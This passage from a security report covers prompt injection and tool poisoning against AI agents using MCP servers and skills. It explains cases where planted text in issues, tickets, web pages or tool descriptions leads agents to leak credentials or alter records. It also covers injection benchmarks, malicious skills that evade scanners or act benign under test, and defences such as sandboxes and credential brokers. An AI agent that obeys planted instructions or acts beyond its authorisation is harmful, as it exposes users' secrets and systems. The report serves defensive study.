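Supabase offers row-level security, rules that determine which rows of a table each user can access. General Analysis pointed out that the agent used a role that bypasses these rules. In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase replies that MCP itself does not bypass them, but concedes that the server had higher privileges in this case. Both descriptions are accurate. The rules still applied to the attacker, but not to the agent carrying out the attacker's instructions.

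Supabase also said that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. It had tried to prevent attacks by surrounding query results with warnings not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with models that detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company now advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data (the live data of real users), and to use a development database or anonymised records instead.

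That advice is sound but hard for some of Supabase's customers to follow. The company says that people who build apps mostly by prompting an AI often work directly on the live database and have no security team to stop them.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names the three conditions that make these thefts possible. The agent has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker can influence, and it can send data to the attacker. The GitHub and Supabase servers each provided all three. A user can also create the combination by connecting several tools, even if no single tool provides all three.

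The attacker's text can enter through routes that users may not consider public. Willison (2025) describes an attack, found by Zenity Labs, in which a customer's email to a support desk becomes a ticket in Jira, a work-tracking system, and a developer's coding agent later reads it. Willison also describes a case, credited to the security company PromptArmor, in which a web page with a software integration guide contained instructions in type one pixel high. The instructions led Google's Antigravity coding tool to collect credentials and send them to a malicious site by visiting it.

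It can also be hard to spot how data could leak. A tool that only fetches web pages can leak data because the requested address may contain a secret. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes an old Slack server from Anthropic that could leak data through link previews. When an agent posts a link, Slack may request the linked page to create a preview, and the request sends any secret in the address to the site's owner, even if nobody clicks the link.

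Removing any one of the three conditions would prevent the theft in the running example:

| Condition removed | What the developer could do | What this costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Turn off the file reader and start a session that contains no secrets | The assistant cannot use her project files |
| Untrusted text | Let the assistant read only material that the company wrote | It cannot summarise the outside page |
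| A way out | Prevent every tool from sending data outside approved destinations | Some web pages and services become unavailable |

She loses the least with the first option, because summarising a page about delivery routes does not require her files. She needs a new session because the key may already be in the context from earlier work, and turning off the file reader would not remove it.

Other tasks may require all three conditions. An assistant that answers customers' emails has to read what strangers write, look up private records and send replies. Willison notes that vendors usually fix data theft in their own products by blocking the route by which the data leaves. They cannot do this for users who combine tools from different companies, since no single vendor controls the combination.

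### Changing records without a way out

An attacker needs less to corrupt records than to steal them. If the delivery-routes page leads the assistant to change the depot's address in the company's schedule, drivers will go to the wrong place even though no data has left the company. The attacker only needs to get text in front of an agent that can write to the schedule. The agent doesn't have to read anything secret, and the attacker doesn't have to receive anything. In Hardy's original case, too, the user destroyed the billing records without learning what was in them.

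The security company Cato Networks demonstrated both kinds of harm against the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes Jira. An outsider files a support ticket containing instructions, and an employee uses an AI feature that reads it. Willison, in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, explains that the instructions run with the employee's privileges. They can make the AI copy internal data into the attacker's ticket or alter data inside the system. Blocking all traffic to outside addresses would stop neither, because the ticket is already in the company's own system.

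In read-only mode, Supabase's server doesn't let the agent change records. This blocks the method the support-ticket attack used to leak data, which was to write a new message. But the agent could still read the token table and send its contents out through another tool, such as one for web requests.

Guidelines for users have started to cover this wider set of harms. According to a Willison post republished by Glama (2025), the lethal trifecta partly inspired Meta's Agents Rule of Two. The rule treats the ability to change data as seriously as the ability to send it out.

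### Ordinary bugs that planted text can reach

Some tools have bugs that let them do more than their developers intended. Such a bug may be harmless when only the user chooses the tool's inputs, since she has little reason to attack her own laptop. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) explains that when an agent calls the tool, an attacker can use planted text to make the model choose inputs that trigger the bug.

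Anthropic's own server for Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, had three such flaws. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reports that an attacker could exploit them by influencing something the agent read, such as a project's introductory file:

| Flaw | What it allowed |
|---|---|
| The server ignored a setting that limited it to one repository | Access to any Git repository on the machine |
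| The tool for creating repositories accepted any location | Turning a private folder, such as one with SSH keys, into a repository and reading its files |
| The tool for comparing versions passed its input to Git unchecked | Overwriting a file, usually with nothing |

The first flaw is a particular problem for developers trying to avoid the lethal trifecta. Restricting the server to one harmless repository was a sensible precaution, but the server never enforced it. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) confirms that the server didn't check whether the location in a tool call was inside the permitted one.

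The flaws became more serious when the agent could also write files, through Anthropic's filesystem server or a coding editor. Git can be configured in a project's settings to run commands automatically when a user stages files for a commit. An attacker could have the agent create a repository, add a malicious command to its settings, and stage a file to run the command. Each tool's step looked minor by itself, so someone assessing only the Git server could have missed the danger.

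Cyata's claim that the flaws worked in any configuration is true only of reading and deleting files. Running commands required the second tool, and an attacker could see a file that had been read into the context only if there was also a way to send it out.

The repair took almost six months. Cyata reported the first problems on 24 June 2025, and the next day the report was marked "informative", meaning it did not count as a vulnerability. Anthropic reopened the report in July after the researchers showed more serious effects, and committed a fix on 17 December. Techzine reports that the fix removed the tool for creating repositories. The Hacker News lists version 2025.12.18 as fixing the other two flaws.

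Planted text can also make an agent use the Puppeteer server, the browser-control package that Glow Labs studied, to start another program instead of the browser. According to Help Net Security, the host allows this because the developer has already given permission for web browsing. Glow Labs reported the flaw, and the maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and no longer maintained it.

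Similar errors exist in servers from other large projects. Researchers at Akamai, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, used an AI-assisted tool to review about 300 official MCP servers. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* reports vulnerabilities in the servers for three databases, Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS. The Doris server was open to SQL injection, which parameterised queries prevent. Three is a minimum, because an automated review can miss flaws.

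A programmer can fix these bugs by adding the missing check, which protects users from that flaw even if the model obeys the planted text. The GitHub case is different because GitHub's server wasn't missing such a check.

### Instructions passed between agents

Companies increasingly connect agents to one another, so planted text may pass through several of them before it does harm. In October 2026 the French site Developpez published *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, which describes attacks that the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated on systems connected with organisations including Google, JPMorgan Chase, the security company Rapid7 and the US federal government.

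In these attacks, hostile text first reaches a minor agent, such as one that translates documents. That agent passes the text on as an ordinary task. The next agent might have refused the same request from an outsider, but it carries out the task because it trusts other agents inside the company. Its position resembles that of Hardy's compiler, except that the outsider's request now comes through an agent with a valid identity.

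The most serious flaw in Mohiuddin's report, rated 8 out of 10 for severity, was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. The Toolbox sent web requests and followed redirects without checking where they led. An attacker who could influence part of the requested address could make the Toolbox contact an internal service that outsiders can't reach. Google fixed this by adding lists of permitted and forbidden network addresses, and the Toolbox now rejects an unsafe starting address when it launches. A related flaw at Rapid7 was rated 2.7.

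Mohiuddin calls the technique "protocol pivoting" because the text may arrive through MCP and continue through a different standard for communication between agents. Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers it a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Vervier's description fits the mechanism better, since each agent in the chain still fails by obeying text from an outside party. But the new name does draw attention to the risk that a security team checks what enters the company and not what its agents send one another.

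### How often models obey hostile tool results

A model that always ignored planted instructions would prevent all these attacks, including those that exploit bugs. In 2024, researchers began measuring how often models obey such instructions. The InjecAgent benchmark (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) placed hostile instructions in simulated tool results and tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases. An agent based on GPT-4 obeyed in 24% of cases, and adding a stock phrase that urged the model to comply nearly doubled the rate.

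AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the tests more realistic by giving agents working tools in simulated settings such as email, banking and travel. It recorded whether the agents completed the user's task as well as whether they obeyed the attacker, which helps distinguish an agent that resists an attack from one too weak to carry it out. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 629 security tests.

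Results on fixed tests soon proved a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute used AgentDojo to test an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, but a new one that human testers developed against that model succeeded in 81%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates in the original evaluations were near zero for most of them.

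Some later models resist fixed attacks much better, as GPT-5 did when MCP Security Bench disguised tool results as user messages. But the setting can matter as much as the model, and a perfect score in one setting may not carry over to another. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports the company's own tests with attacks that adapted to the model's responses. In coding tasks, none succeeded, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these figures don't describe the best current ones.

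### How small rates grow

An attacker can often try many times, for example by filing a new support ticket after each failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and more than 99% after 500. Some products claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate Willison calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past such a product, an attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

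The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 show the difference:

| Attempts | Chance of success if attempts were independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% (the measured rate) | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The measured rate grows more slowly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. An attacker tends to succeed early in the easy ones and keep failing in the hard ones. The formula can also underestimate the rate, because an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance the next time.

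Independence matters less when an attacker targets many people at once. If 10,000 assistants read the delivery-routes page and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the attacker will average ten successes, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Assistants that run the same model may well obey or ignore the page together, so none might obey one week and hundreds the next.

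## Who checks a tool, and what the checks catch

Anyone who wants to know whether the weather tool is safe can read its description, read its code, or run it in a sandbox and watch what it does. The developer could do all of this herself, but most users rely on the directory that lists the tool, the software that loads it or a security company's scanner. Each kind of check can catch attacks that the others miss:

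| Attack | Reading the description | Reading the code | Running it in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant's calculator, with instructions in its description | Could catch it | Would find only addition | Could catch it, if the test agent obeys |
| rankaj, the weather skill that stole .env files | Would find a weather skill | Could catch it | Could catch it |
| postmark-mcp, which copied emails to its developer | Would find an email tool | Could catch it from version 1.0.16 | Might miss it, because the emails go to Postmark as usual |
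| AIR's skill, which relied on a page that later changed | Would find ordinary setup steps | Would find nothing hostile | Would miss it until the page changed |
| The issue planted on GitHub | Nothing to find | Nothing to find | Nothing to find |

Checking the tool would not have helped in the GitHub case, because the tool itself was sound. In the other cases, "could catch it" assumes that the check works well, and many checks do not.

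### Checking the description

A description scanner searches a tool's description for hostile instructions, using fixed patterns or a language model. It doesn't need the tool's code, so it also works for tools on remote servers, and a host can run it on every connection.

Hostile text is common enough in malicious tools to be worth looking for. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that OX Security, a security vendor, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the skills that OX flagged. Code that runs as soon as someone installs or loads the component appeared in 16% of the flagged servers and none of the flagged skills. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't show how common hostile tools are overall.

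But pattern scanners miss much of this text. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner rejected fewer than half of their attack scenarios. A description can also mislead a model without containing any instruction a scanner would recognise as hostile.

Ye and colleagues describe two real MCP servers that look up programming documentation, Context7 and exa-mcp-server. The description of exa-mcp-server strongly encourages models to use it for any task involving code and promises the "highest quality" results. A model may therefore choose it even when the user has asked for Context7. Someone has to compare such a promise with what the tool does to find out whether it is true.

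### Writing the description from the code

TrustDesc, a system by Ye and colleagues, discards the tool author's description and writes a new one from the code. It first finds the code that each tool uses, since the tools on a server often share functions. For example, one tool for finding scientific papers calls a shared search function that can filter by year. The tool never passes a year, so the filter can't work, and TrustDesc removes it before describing the tool.

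A tool's author could also plant misleading text in the code, so TrustDesc deletes the programmer's comments and shortens long names before a language model writes a description of the remaining code. TrustDesc then turns the claims in the new description into small tasks, runs the tool on them and has a language model examine the logs. It deletes any claim that fails.

The researchers tested the generated descriptions on 208 tasks with 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. Agents completed more tasks with these than with the original descriptions, an average improvement of 4.3%. Each description cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds to write, so a directory could afford to generate one for every tool whose code it has.

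The researchers also made inferior copies of tools to see whether agents would avoid them. With TrustDesc's descriptions, agents still chose the copy in 18.8% of cases when it lacked one important function, 14.5% when it lacked two, and 41.6% when it lacked only its security checks. A description of what a tool does may not reveal that the tool is unsafe.

An attacker who knows about TrustDesc can write code that misleads the model that describes the code. In tests, between 44.7% and 67.4% of these attacks succeeded, which is a serious weakness. Ye and colleagues still call the system resilient because the success rate did not climb steadily over 15 rounds of revision.

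The design also assumes that attackers rarely put malicious code in tools. Both rankaj and postmark-mcp contained malicious code, and TrustDesc is not meant to catch such tools. The TrustDesc paper describes code scanners as a complement to it.

### Checking the code

Most scanners read a tool's files without running them, which is called static analysis. Some look for suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. Some trace whether data from a sensitive source could reach a network connection. Others ask a language model whether the files look malicious. Several combine these methods.

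Static scanners are fast and examine code that a short test run might never reach, but their accuracy is a problem. In MalTool's tests, the scanner that caught the most malicious tools also flagged most of the harmless ones. Attackers can also disguise a skill so that static scanners usually miss it, while it still does the same harm. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed this in tests with 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub.

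A code scanner, however good, needs access to the code. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX found that 67% of MCP servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where outsiders can't verify which code is running. OX also reported that 82% were malicious in the first version it saw. A host that stores a hash of such a tool and checks for changes would miss the attack, because the tool was malicious from the start.

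Since the ClawHavoc campaign, VirusTotal has automatically scanned every skill published on the ClawHub marketplace, partly with a language model that assesses what the skill does. The Decoder reports that ClawHub approves skills that look harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks those the scan identifies as malicious. It rescans all active skills every day, so it may detect when an author changes one.

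OpenClaw itself warned that this would not catch everything. iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* quotes the project as saying that a skill with malicious instructions in natural language "won't trigger a virus signature". The language model may recognise some of these instructions, but an attacker can also hide them. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) addresses this problem, drawing on an analysis of 35,878 skills.

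A directory can also give users false confidence by displaying the result of a scan. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that AIR's test skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. The skill contained nothing hostile at the time of the scans.

AIR later reported a criminal campaign, TrojanPony, that also got past scanners. In *专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that the attackers copied popular skills for Claude Code, kept their features working and added malware that steals passwords from Windows computers. AIR counted 487 affected code repositories, 413 of which were surviving copies of the malicious skills. On 26 November, skills.sh still listed one of these skills and showed it had passed three independent scans. Nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal.

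### Following secrets through a sandbox

Ji and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology built SkillDetonate, a detector that judges a skill by what it does when used. It has an agent follow the skill's instructions in a sandbox and records the system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or send data. An attacker can disguise code, but stealing a key still requires reading it and sending it somewhere.

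Suppose SkillDetonate tests a weather skill like rankaj:

| What the skill does | What SkillDetonate does |
|---|---|
| The agent runs the skill's script, which tries to open .env | It intercepts the request and returns a marker, such as #data1, in place of the file's contents |
| The script encodes what it received and saves it in a new file | It treats the new file as marked too, because the script had read marked data |
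| The script sends the new file to an outside address | It reports a theft, because marked data has gone to a destination that is not on its trusted list |

The real key never enters the sandbox. SkillDetonate tracks which programs have read marked data and which files they have written since, so it doesn't have to recognise the marker after the script encodes, compresses or encrypts it.

Data that passes through the agent's context is harder to track, because a model might read a secret through one tool and pass it to another with no file connecting the two. But the model in the sandbox has seen only a marker, #data1, in place of the secret. If #data1 appears in the inputs of a later tool call, the data must have come from the sensitive file.

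SkillDetonate also looks for damage. Once the agent has read the skill, its programs may write only to approved folders, and SkillDetonate reports any program that the skill installs, downloads or runs from an untrusted source. This could catch a fake prerequisite like those in ClawHavoc, if the agent installs it. If a skill creates new instructions while it runs, SkillDetonate passes them to the agent and watches what happens.

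Tracking the data mainly reduced false alarms. Without it, the detector flagged 16% of sound skills instead of 2%, while the share of attacks it caught fell only from 96.7% to 95.8%. A skill that reads a key and also fetches a web page can look like it is stealing the key unless the detector can tell whether the request contained the key.

### How well the sandbox works

The researchers compared SkillDetonate with a scanner from Cisco and with an agent that simply received the question of whether a skill was malicious. They used 150 synthetic malicious skills from SkillJect, a benchmark of hostile instructions, and 622 real ones from MalSkillBench. The table gives the results for skills in their original form:

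| Detector | Synthetic malicious skills caught | Real malicious skills caught | Sound skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 64.0% | 98.6% | 2% |
| An agent asked for its opinion | 55.3% | 84.1% | 0% |
| SkillDetonate | 98.0% | 87.6% | 2% |

SkillDetonate detected an average of 97% of synthetic attacks and 87% of real ones, counting disguised versions of the same skills, and raised false alarms on 2% of harmless skills. The disguises had little effect on its detection rates.

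On the real skills in their original form, however, Cisco's static scanner did better. Most of these skills come from a few large campaigns that used the same trick, which may make them easy to recognise. A sandbox is therefore most useful against attackers who are new or have tried to hide. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping static scanners as a lightweight first filter, but not trusting a skill just because it passes one.

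The 87% is also somewhat favourable to SkillDetonate. MalSkillBench contains 703 real malicious skills, and the researchers left out 81 whose attacks they could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. Counting all 81 as misses would lower the detection rate to about 77%. The researchers also excluded synthetic attacks that relied on deceiving a person, as some ClawHavoc attacks did.

In most of the misses among the real skills, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out, so there was nothing to detect. This is weak evidence that the skill is safe, because another model might obey the same instruction. Other attacks needed a server that had gone offline, or an account or API key that the sandbox lacked. A few tests ran out of time after 15 minutes.

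An attacker can also write a skill that behaves well when it seems to be running in a test. More realistic sandboxes and repeated runs would help, and Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent specifically to follow every instruction in a skill. No finite set of tests can rule out an attack that waits for some other condition, such as a particular date.

Each test took about two and a half minutes, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* describes this as reasonable for a check that runs once, at installation. But skills change, so a marketplace should repeat the check. Testing all of ClawHub's roughly 10,700 skills every day would require about 19 sandboxes running around the clock, which a marketplace could probably afford. A user who had to wait for a test before each update might turn the tests off.

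### How often a warning is right

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false warnings when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a directory has 10,000 skills and 1% of them, or 100, are malicious. A detector with SkillDetonate's 97% detection rate and 2% false-positive rate would catch 97 of the malicious skills and wrongly flag 198 of the other 9,900. About a third of its 295 warnings would be right.

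In general, the chance that a flagged skill is malicious is:

P = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Here b is the share of all skills that are malicious (the base rate), s is the share of malicious skills that the detector catches, and f is the share of sound skills that it flags. With s at 97% and f at 2%, the result depends heavily on b:

| Share of skills that are malicious | Malicious skills caught, per 10,000 | Sound skills flagged, per 10,000 | Chance that a warning is right |
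|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 16 | 200 | 7% |
| 1% | 97 | 198 | 33% |
| 1.9% | 184 | 196 | 48% |
| 11.9% | 1,154 | 176 | 87% |

Liu and colleagues confirmed the lowest share of malicious skills, in two large directories, and Koi counted the highest, on ClawHub at the height of ClawHavoc. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) falls between them, with 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or about 1.9% if each was in a different skill. Because the shares differ, most of the same detector's alerts could be correct on one marketplace and false on another.

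The 2% false alarm rate is less certain than it appears in the table, because it comes from three warnings in 150 tests on sound benchmark skills, including disguised versions. If the true rate were 5% and the base rate were 1%, about one warning in six would be right.

Real collections may also contain more harmless skills that look like credential stealers, such as the password managers that Liu and colleagues had to rule out. Only about one in five of the skills that behaved suspiciously in their sandbox proved malicious.

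A warning that is right a third of the time can still be very useful to a directory's staff, who would need to examine 295 skills instead of 10,000. Skills that pass would also be much safer than average, since only three of the 9,705 unflagged skills in the example would be malicious, or 13 of 9,715 if the detector caught 87% of attacks instead of 97%. But if the directory automatically blocked every flagged skill, two thirds of the skills it blocked would be legitimate.

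### Five rejected reports

The software that connects tools to a model could run its own check each time it loads a tool. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that checks tool descriptions for hostile text. They sent five reports on this and related weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five.

The maintainers of MCP's official SDK received a report about rug pulls. A server can notify the host when its list of tools changes, but a malicious server could withhold the notification. The maintainers answered that the real protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". They are right about the notification, but reviewing calls is a weak safeguard when a changed description can alter how the model uses another, trusted tool.

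LangChain, the most downloaded framework in the study, rejected two reports. On tool descriptions, it replied that its library is supposed to pass on what the server provides, and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". LangChain has a good case, because developers need a library to behave predictably, and one that blocked or rewrote descriptions could break legitimate tools. Even the simple scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli tested raised some false alarms.

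LangChain also rejected a report that its library silently skipped checking the inputs of MCP tools against their schemas, replying that this was intended. This rejection is harder to defend, because checking whether an input has the right type does not require judging whether a sentence is hostile.

Microsoft rejected a report about AutoGen, its framework for building agents, because "the attacker must already control the MCP server" and AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The company deepset gave a similar answer about its framework, Haystack. It called the behaviour a matter of trusted configuration and said users should vet an outside server like any other outside service, but it agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

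This reasoning fits a company that connects an agent to servers it runs itself. Shaikh and Montaruli reply that it doesn't fit people who install servers from public directories, where the attacker is the person who published the server. The developer in the delivery-scheduling example chose to install the weather tool, but she had no reliable way to vet it.

More broadly, the researchers object that each organisation leaves the check to someone else. The SDK's maintainers rely on the host, LangChain only passes information along, and Microsoft and deepset rely on whoever chose the server. The only remaining defence is the model's resistance, which varied widely in the researchers' tests. No provider guarantees that resistance, and any update could change it.

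Shaikh and Montaruli argue that frameworks could hash descriptions to detect changes and scan the text, all with little overhead. Detecting changes is the strongest part of their case because it doesn't require a framework to decide what counts as hostile. Scanning is more open to dispute, given how much their own scanner missed. Frameworks could make scanning optional, so that developers who need every description to arrive unchanged could leave it off.

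Some frameworks have features that users could mistake for a defence against hostile tool descriptions. Agno can require confirmation before a tool runs, but the user doesn't see what in a description led to the call. The sandbox in smolagents limits what code can do, but hostile descriptions still reach the model. A company that relies on these features may wrongly believe that someone has checked its tools.

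### The dispute over MCP's local transport

OX Security and Anthropic had a similar disagreement in April 2026 over the applications that ran any command a user entered to start a local MCP server.

The researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an application that let users configure their own MCP server. They initially suspected LangChain's MCP adapter, which the application used, but traced the behaviour to Anthropic's code. ITPro reports that both companies called the behaviour expected. Anthropic's reason was that the user can approve or deny the change. This safeguard protects the owner of a laptop better than it protects the other customers of a shared platform.

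Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with MCP adapters, especially for the local transport, and to state that developers are responsible for securing their own code. OX replied that Anthropic was "shifting the blame rather than hardening the protocol". OX had sent more than 30 reports to affected projects, which led to ten CVEs for critical or high-severity flaws and several patches.

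The local transport exists to start programs, so Anthropic could not remove that ability without breaking local servers. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that the refusal to patch suggests the flaw is hard to fix without breaking functionality. But the official code could make mistakes less likely, for example by running only approved commands unless a developer turned that restriction off. The patches show that individual projects can protect themselves once they know about the danger.

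### What official guidance asks

MCP's rules are strictest about logging in. Servers must check that a token was issued for them, and clients must record which authorization server they are using before they open a login page. The rules for tools leave much more to the host. A person should be able to deny a tool call, and hosts should warn users that local servers run with the same privileges as the client. MCP also recommends sandboxes for local servers.

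According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, the MCP specification leaves security "implementation-defined" and has no mandatory requirements for handling tool descriptions. A host can therefore pass a hostile description straight to the model and still comply with the protocol. This makes it hard for researchers to persuade a framework's maintainers that they have broken a rule.

OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes tool poisoning in its 2025 top ten for MCP. In its 2026 guidance, the NSA warns organisations that deploy MCP about its security. These warnings don't settle who should prevent the attacks, and Shaikh and Montaruli see no market or regulatory pressure that would make any one party take responsibility.

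They propose dividing the work. MCP would let clients require a tool's description to stay the same between sessions. Frameworks would scan descriptions and ask for approval of new or changed ones. Organisations that deploy agents would allow only servers whose identity they can verify, plant fake secrets and watch for them leaving their systems, and consider measured attack rates when choosing a model. Organisations can do their part before the protocol or the frameworks change.

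## Limiting what a bad tool or a tricked agent can do

Scanning tools before installation misses some hostile ones, and even resistant models sometimes follow planted instructions. The developer in the delivery-scheduling example would be wise to assume that an attack will eventually get through, and to limit the damage by restricting what the weather tool's code can access and what her assistant can do with her authority.

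### Why agents may always be open to injection

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that there are reasons beyond caution to make this assumption. Most defences try to separate instructions from data, but whether an action is right often depends on facts that can't be determined from the text. Suppose the assistant receives an email saying that the depot has moved and that the developer's manager has approved a change to the schedule. The assistant should make the change if the email is true, but not if an attacker wrote it.

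The formal version of the argument compares two situations in which the assistant observes exactly the same things, including the results of any checks it has made. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has produced the same evidence and the action is wrong. Let p be the probability that the assistant acts. It can't tell the situations apart, so p is the same in both:

chance of obeying the attacker + chance of refusing the honest request = p + (1 − p) = 1

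At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of one half or more. Training can change p, but it can't reduce the sum.

The theorem doesn't prove that such pairs of situations exist in every deployment, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. An assistant that could look up the depot's address in a reliable company register could tell the true email from the false one. The "always" in the title depends on a further judgement that attackers can keep inventing new contexts while each kind of check covers only some of them. This is plausible for an assistant that handles strangers' emails unsupervised, but less so for a web page containing a request for the contents of .env, because a legitimate page about delivery routes has no reason to include one and a rule against complying would block almost no useful work.

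The experiments show that false context can persuade an agent to act without permission. The researchers gave an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 a task that did not authorise it to send anything. A second model then wrote emails meant to make it send a reply, revising them after each failure. This worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common method was to forge an earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. The set-up favoured the attacker because the assistant's instructions told it not to ask the user before sending, and asking would have been the obvious way to expose the forgery.

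### Giving the tool less to reach

A sandbox can run a local tool as a separate process with a restricted view of the disk. The weather tool needs its own program files and perhaps a folder for saved forecasts. It doesn't need the project folder, the notes database or the environment variables that hold other programs' keys. If the sandbox withholds these, a tool like rankaj, the weather skill that stole .env files, won't find the file.

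A network allowlist adds a second limit by restricting which addresses a tool may contact. The weather tool, for example, might be allowed to contact only the forecasting service. Even if a mistake in the sandbox exposed the cloud key, the tool could not send it directly to the attacker's server.

An allowlist controls where data goes, but usually not what the data contains. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a sandbox permits email, so a tricked agent can send secrets in a plausible-looking message. The malicious Postmark package sent its copied emails through Postmark, so it didn't need to connect to an unusual address. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent published the private data on GitHub.

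Remote tools are harder to limit in this way. The developer can't sandbox a program on someone else's machine, and the allowlist has to include the tool's server, which may belong to the attacker.

These limits also don't prevent false results. A weather tool in a perfect sandbox can still falsely report a snowstorm. But the sandbox stops the tool's code from writing directly to the notes database, so a false claim can enter the assistant's memory only if the assistant or its memory software saves it.

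The file reader is a different problem because its job is to open the project's files. The developer could block it from opening .env, but any program the assistant runs to deploy her app would still need the key.

### Keeping the key away from the agent

A credential broker solves this by holding the key in a separate program, which attaches it to requests. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, runs a broker next to each agent. An audit of the existing agents had found credentials in .env files, shell settings and configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

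The agent sends its request to the broker without a key. The broker checks the destination, the size of the request and how many requests the agent has made. It then adds the key, forwards the request to the outside service and returns the response. The key never reaches the model or the code in the agent's container. Without the destination check, an attacker could get the broker to send an authenticated request to the attacker's own server and read the key there.

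*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of this arrangement. Code in a sandbox made a request to GitHub without supplying a credential, and GitHub replied as if to a logged-in user. The code then searched 20 environment variables and 12 places where programs commonly store secrets, but didn't find the credential. The request the code had prepared didn't contain it either, which indicates that the broker added it outside the code's view. All 16 probes gave the expected result and covered the obvious hiding places, but a flaw in the broker could still expose everything it holds.

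A broker prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. If a planted instruction leads the assistant to request the deletion of the company's cloud storage, and the broker permits such requests, the broker will attach the key as usual. The attacker can therefore use the key through the broker without having a copy of it.

That is still an improvement, because the developer can end the misuse by disconnecting the assistant, whereas a copied key keeps working until she revokes it. A request limit also caps the bill the attacker can run up.

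The broker can reduce misuse further by offering a few specific actions instead of general access. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that works this way. The agent receives permission for a narrowly defined web request, or asks the broker to perform an action on a remote machine over SSH. It can't copy that permission and use it elsewhere. The developer could let her assistant check whether the app is running without giving it a way to delete the app.

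Some credentials reach the agent by other routes. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may come across session tokens, or one-time passwords in emails, during its work. A broker that holds the cloud key does not protect a login code in the developer's inbox. The survey also finds that agent software still has no standard way of handling secrets.

### Narrower permissions and fewer questions

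Whoever tricks the assistant can use every permission it holds. Even if its token for the company calendar covered only delivery events and expired after an hour, a tricked assistant could still enter the wrong depot in one, because the token is meant for editing them.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes going further by keeping an agent's keys in hardware, where software can use them but not copy them. A person would sign a statement of what the agent may do and also approve individual actions. Like a broker, the hardware prevents copying but not misuse, which the signed statement and approvals are meant to limit.

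Asking a person can settle the kind of doubt that the impossibility argument depends on. The developer may know that her manager never approved a change of depot, even though nothing in the assistant's context shows this. But asking her helps only if she thinks about the question. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that repeated prompts can cause "confirmation fatigue" and leave users open to social engineering. They don't measure the effect, but someone who has approved dozens of harmless file reads will probably approve the next one without reading it.

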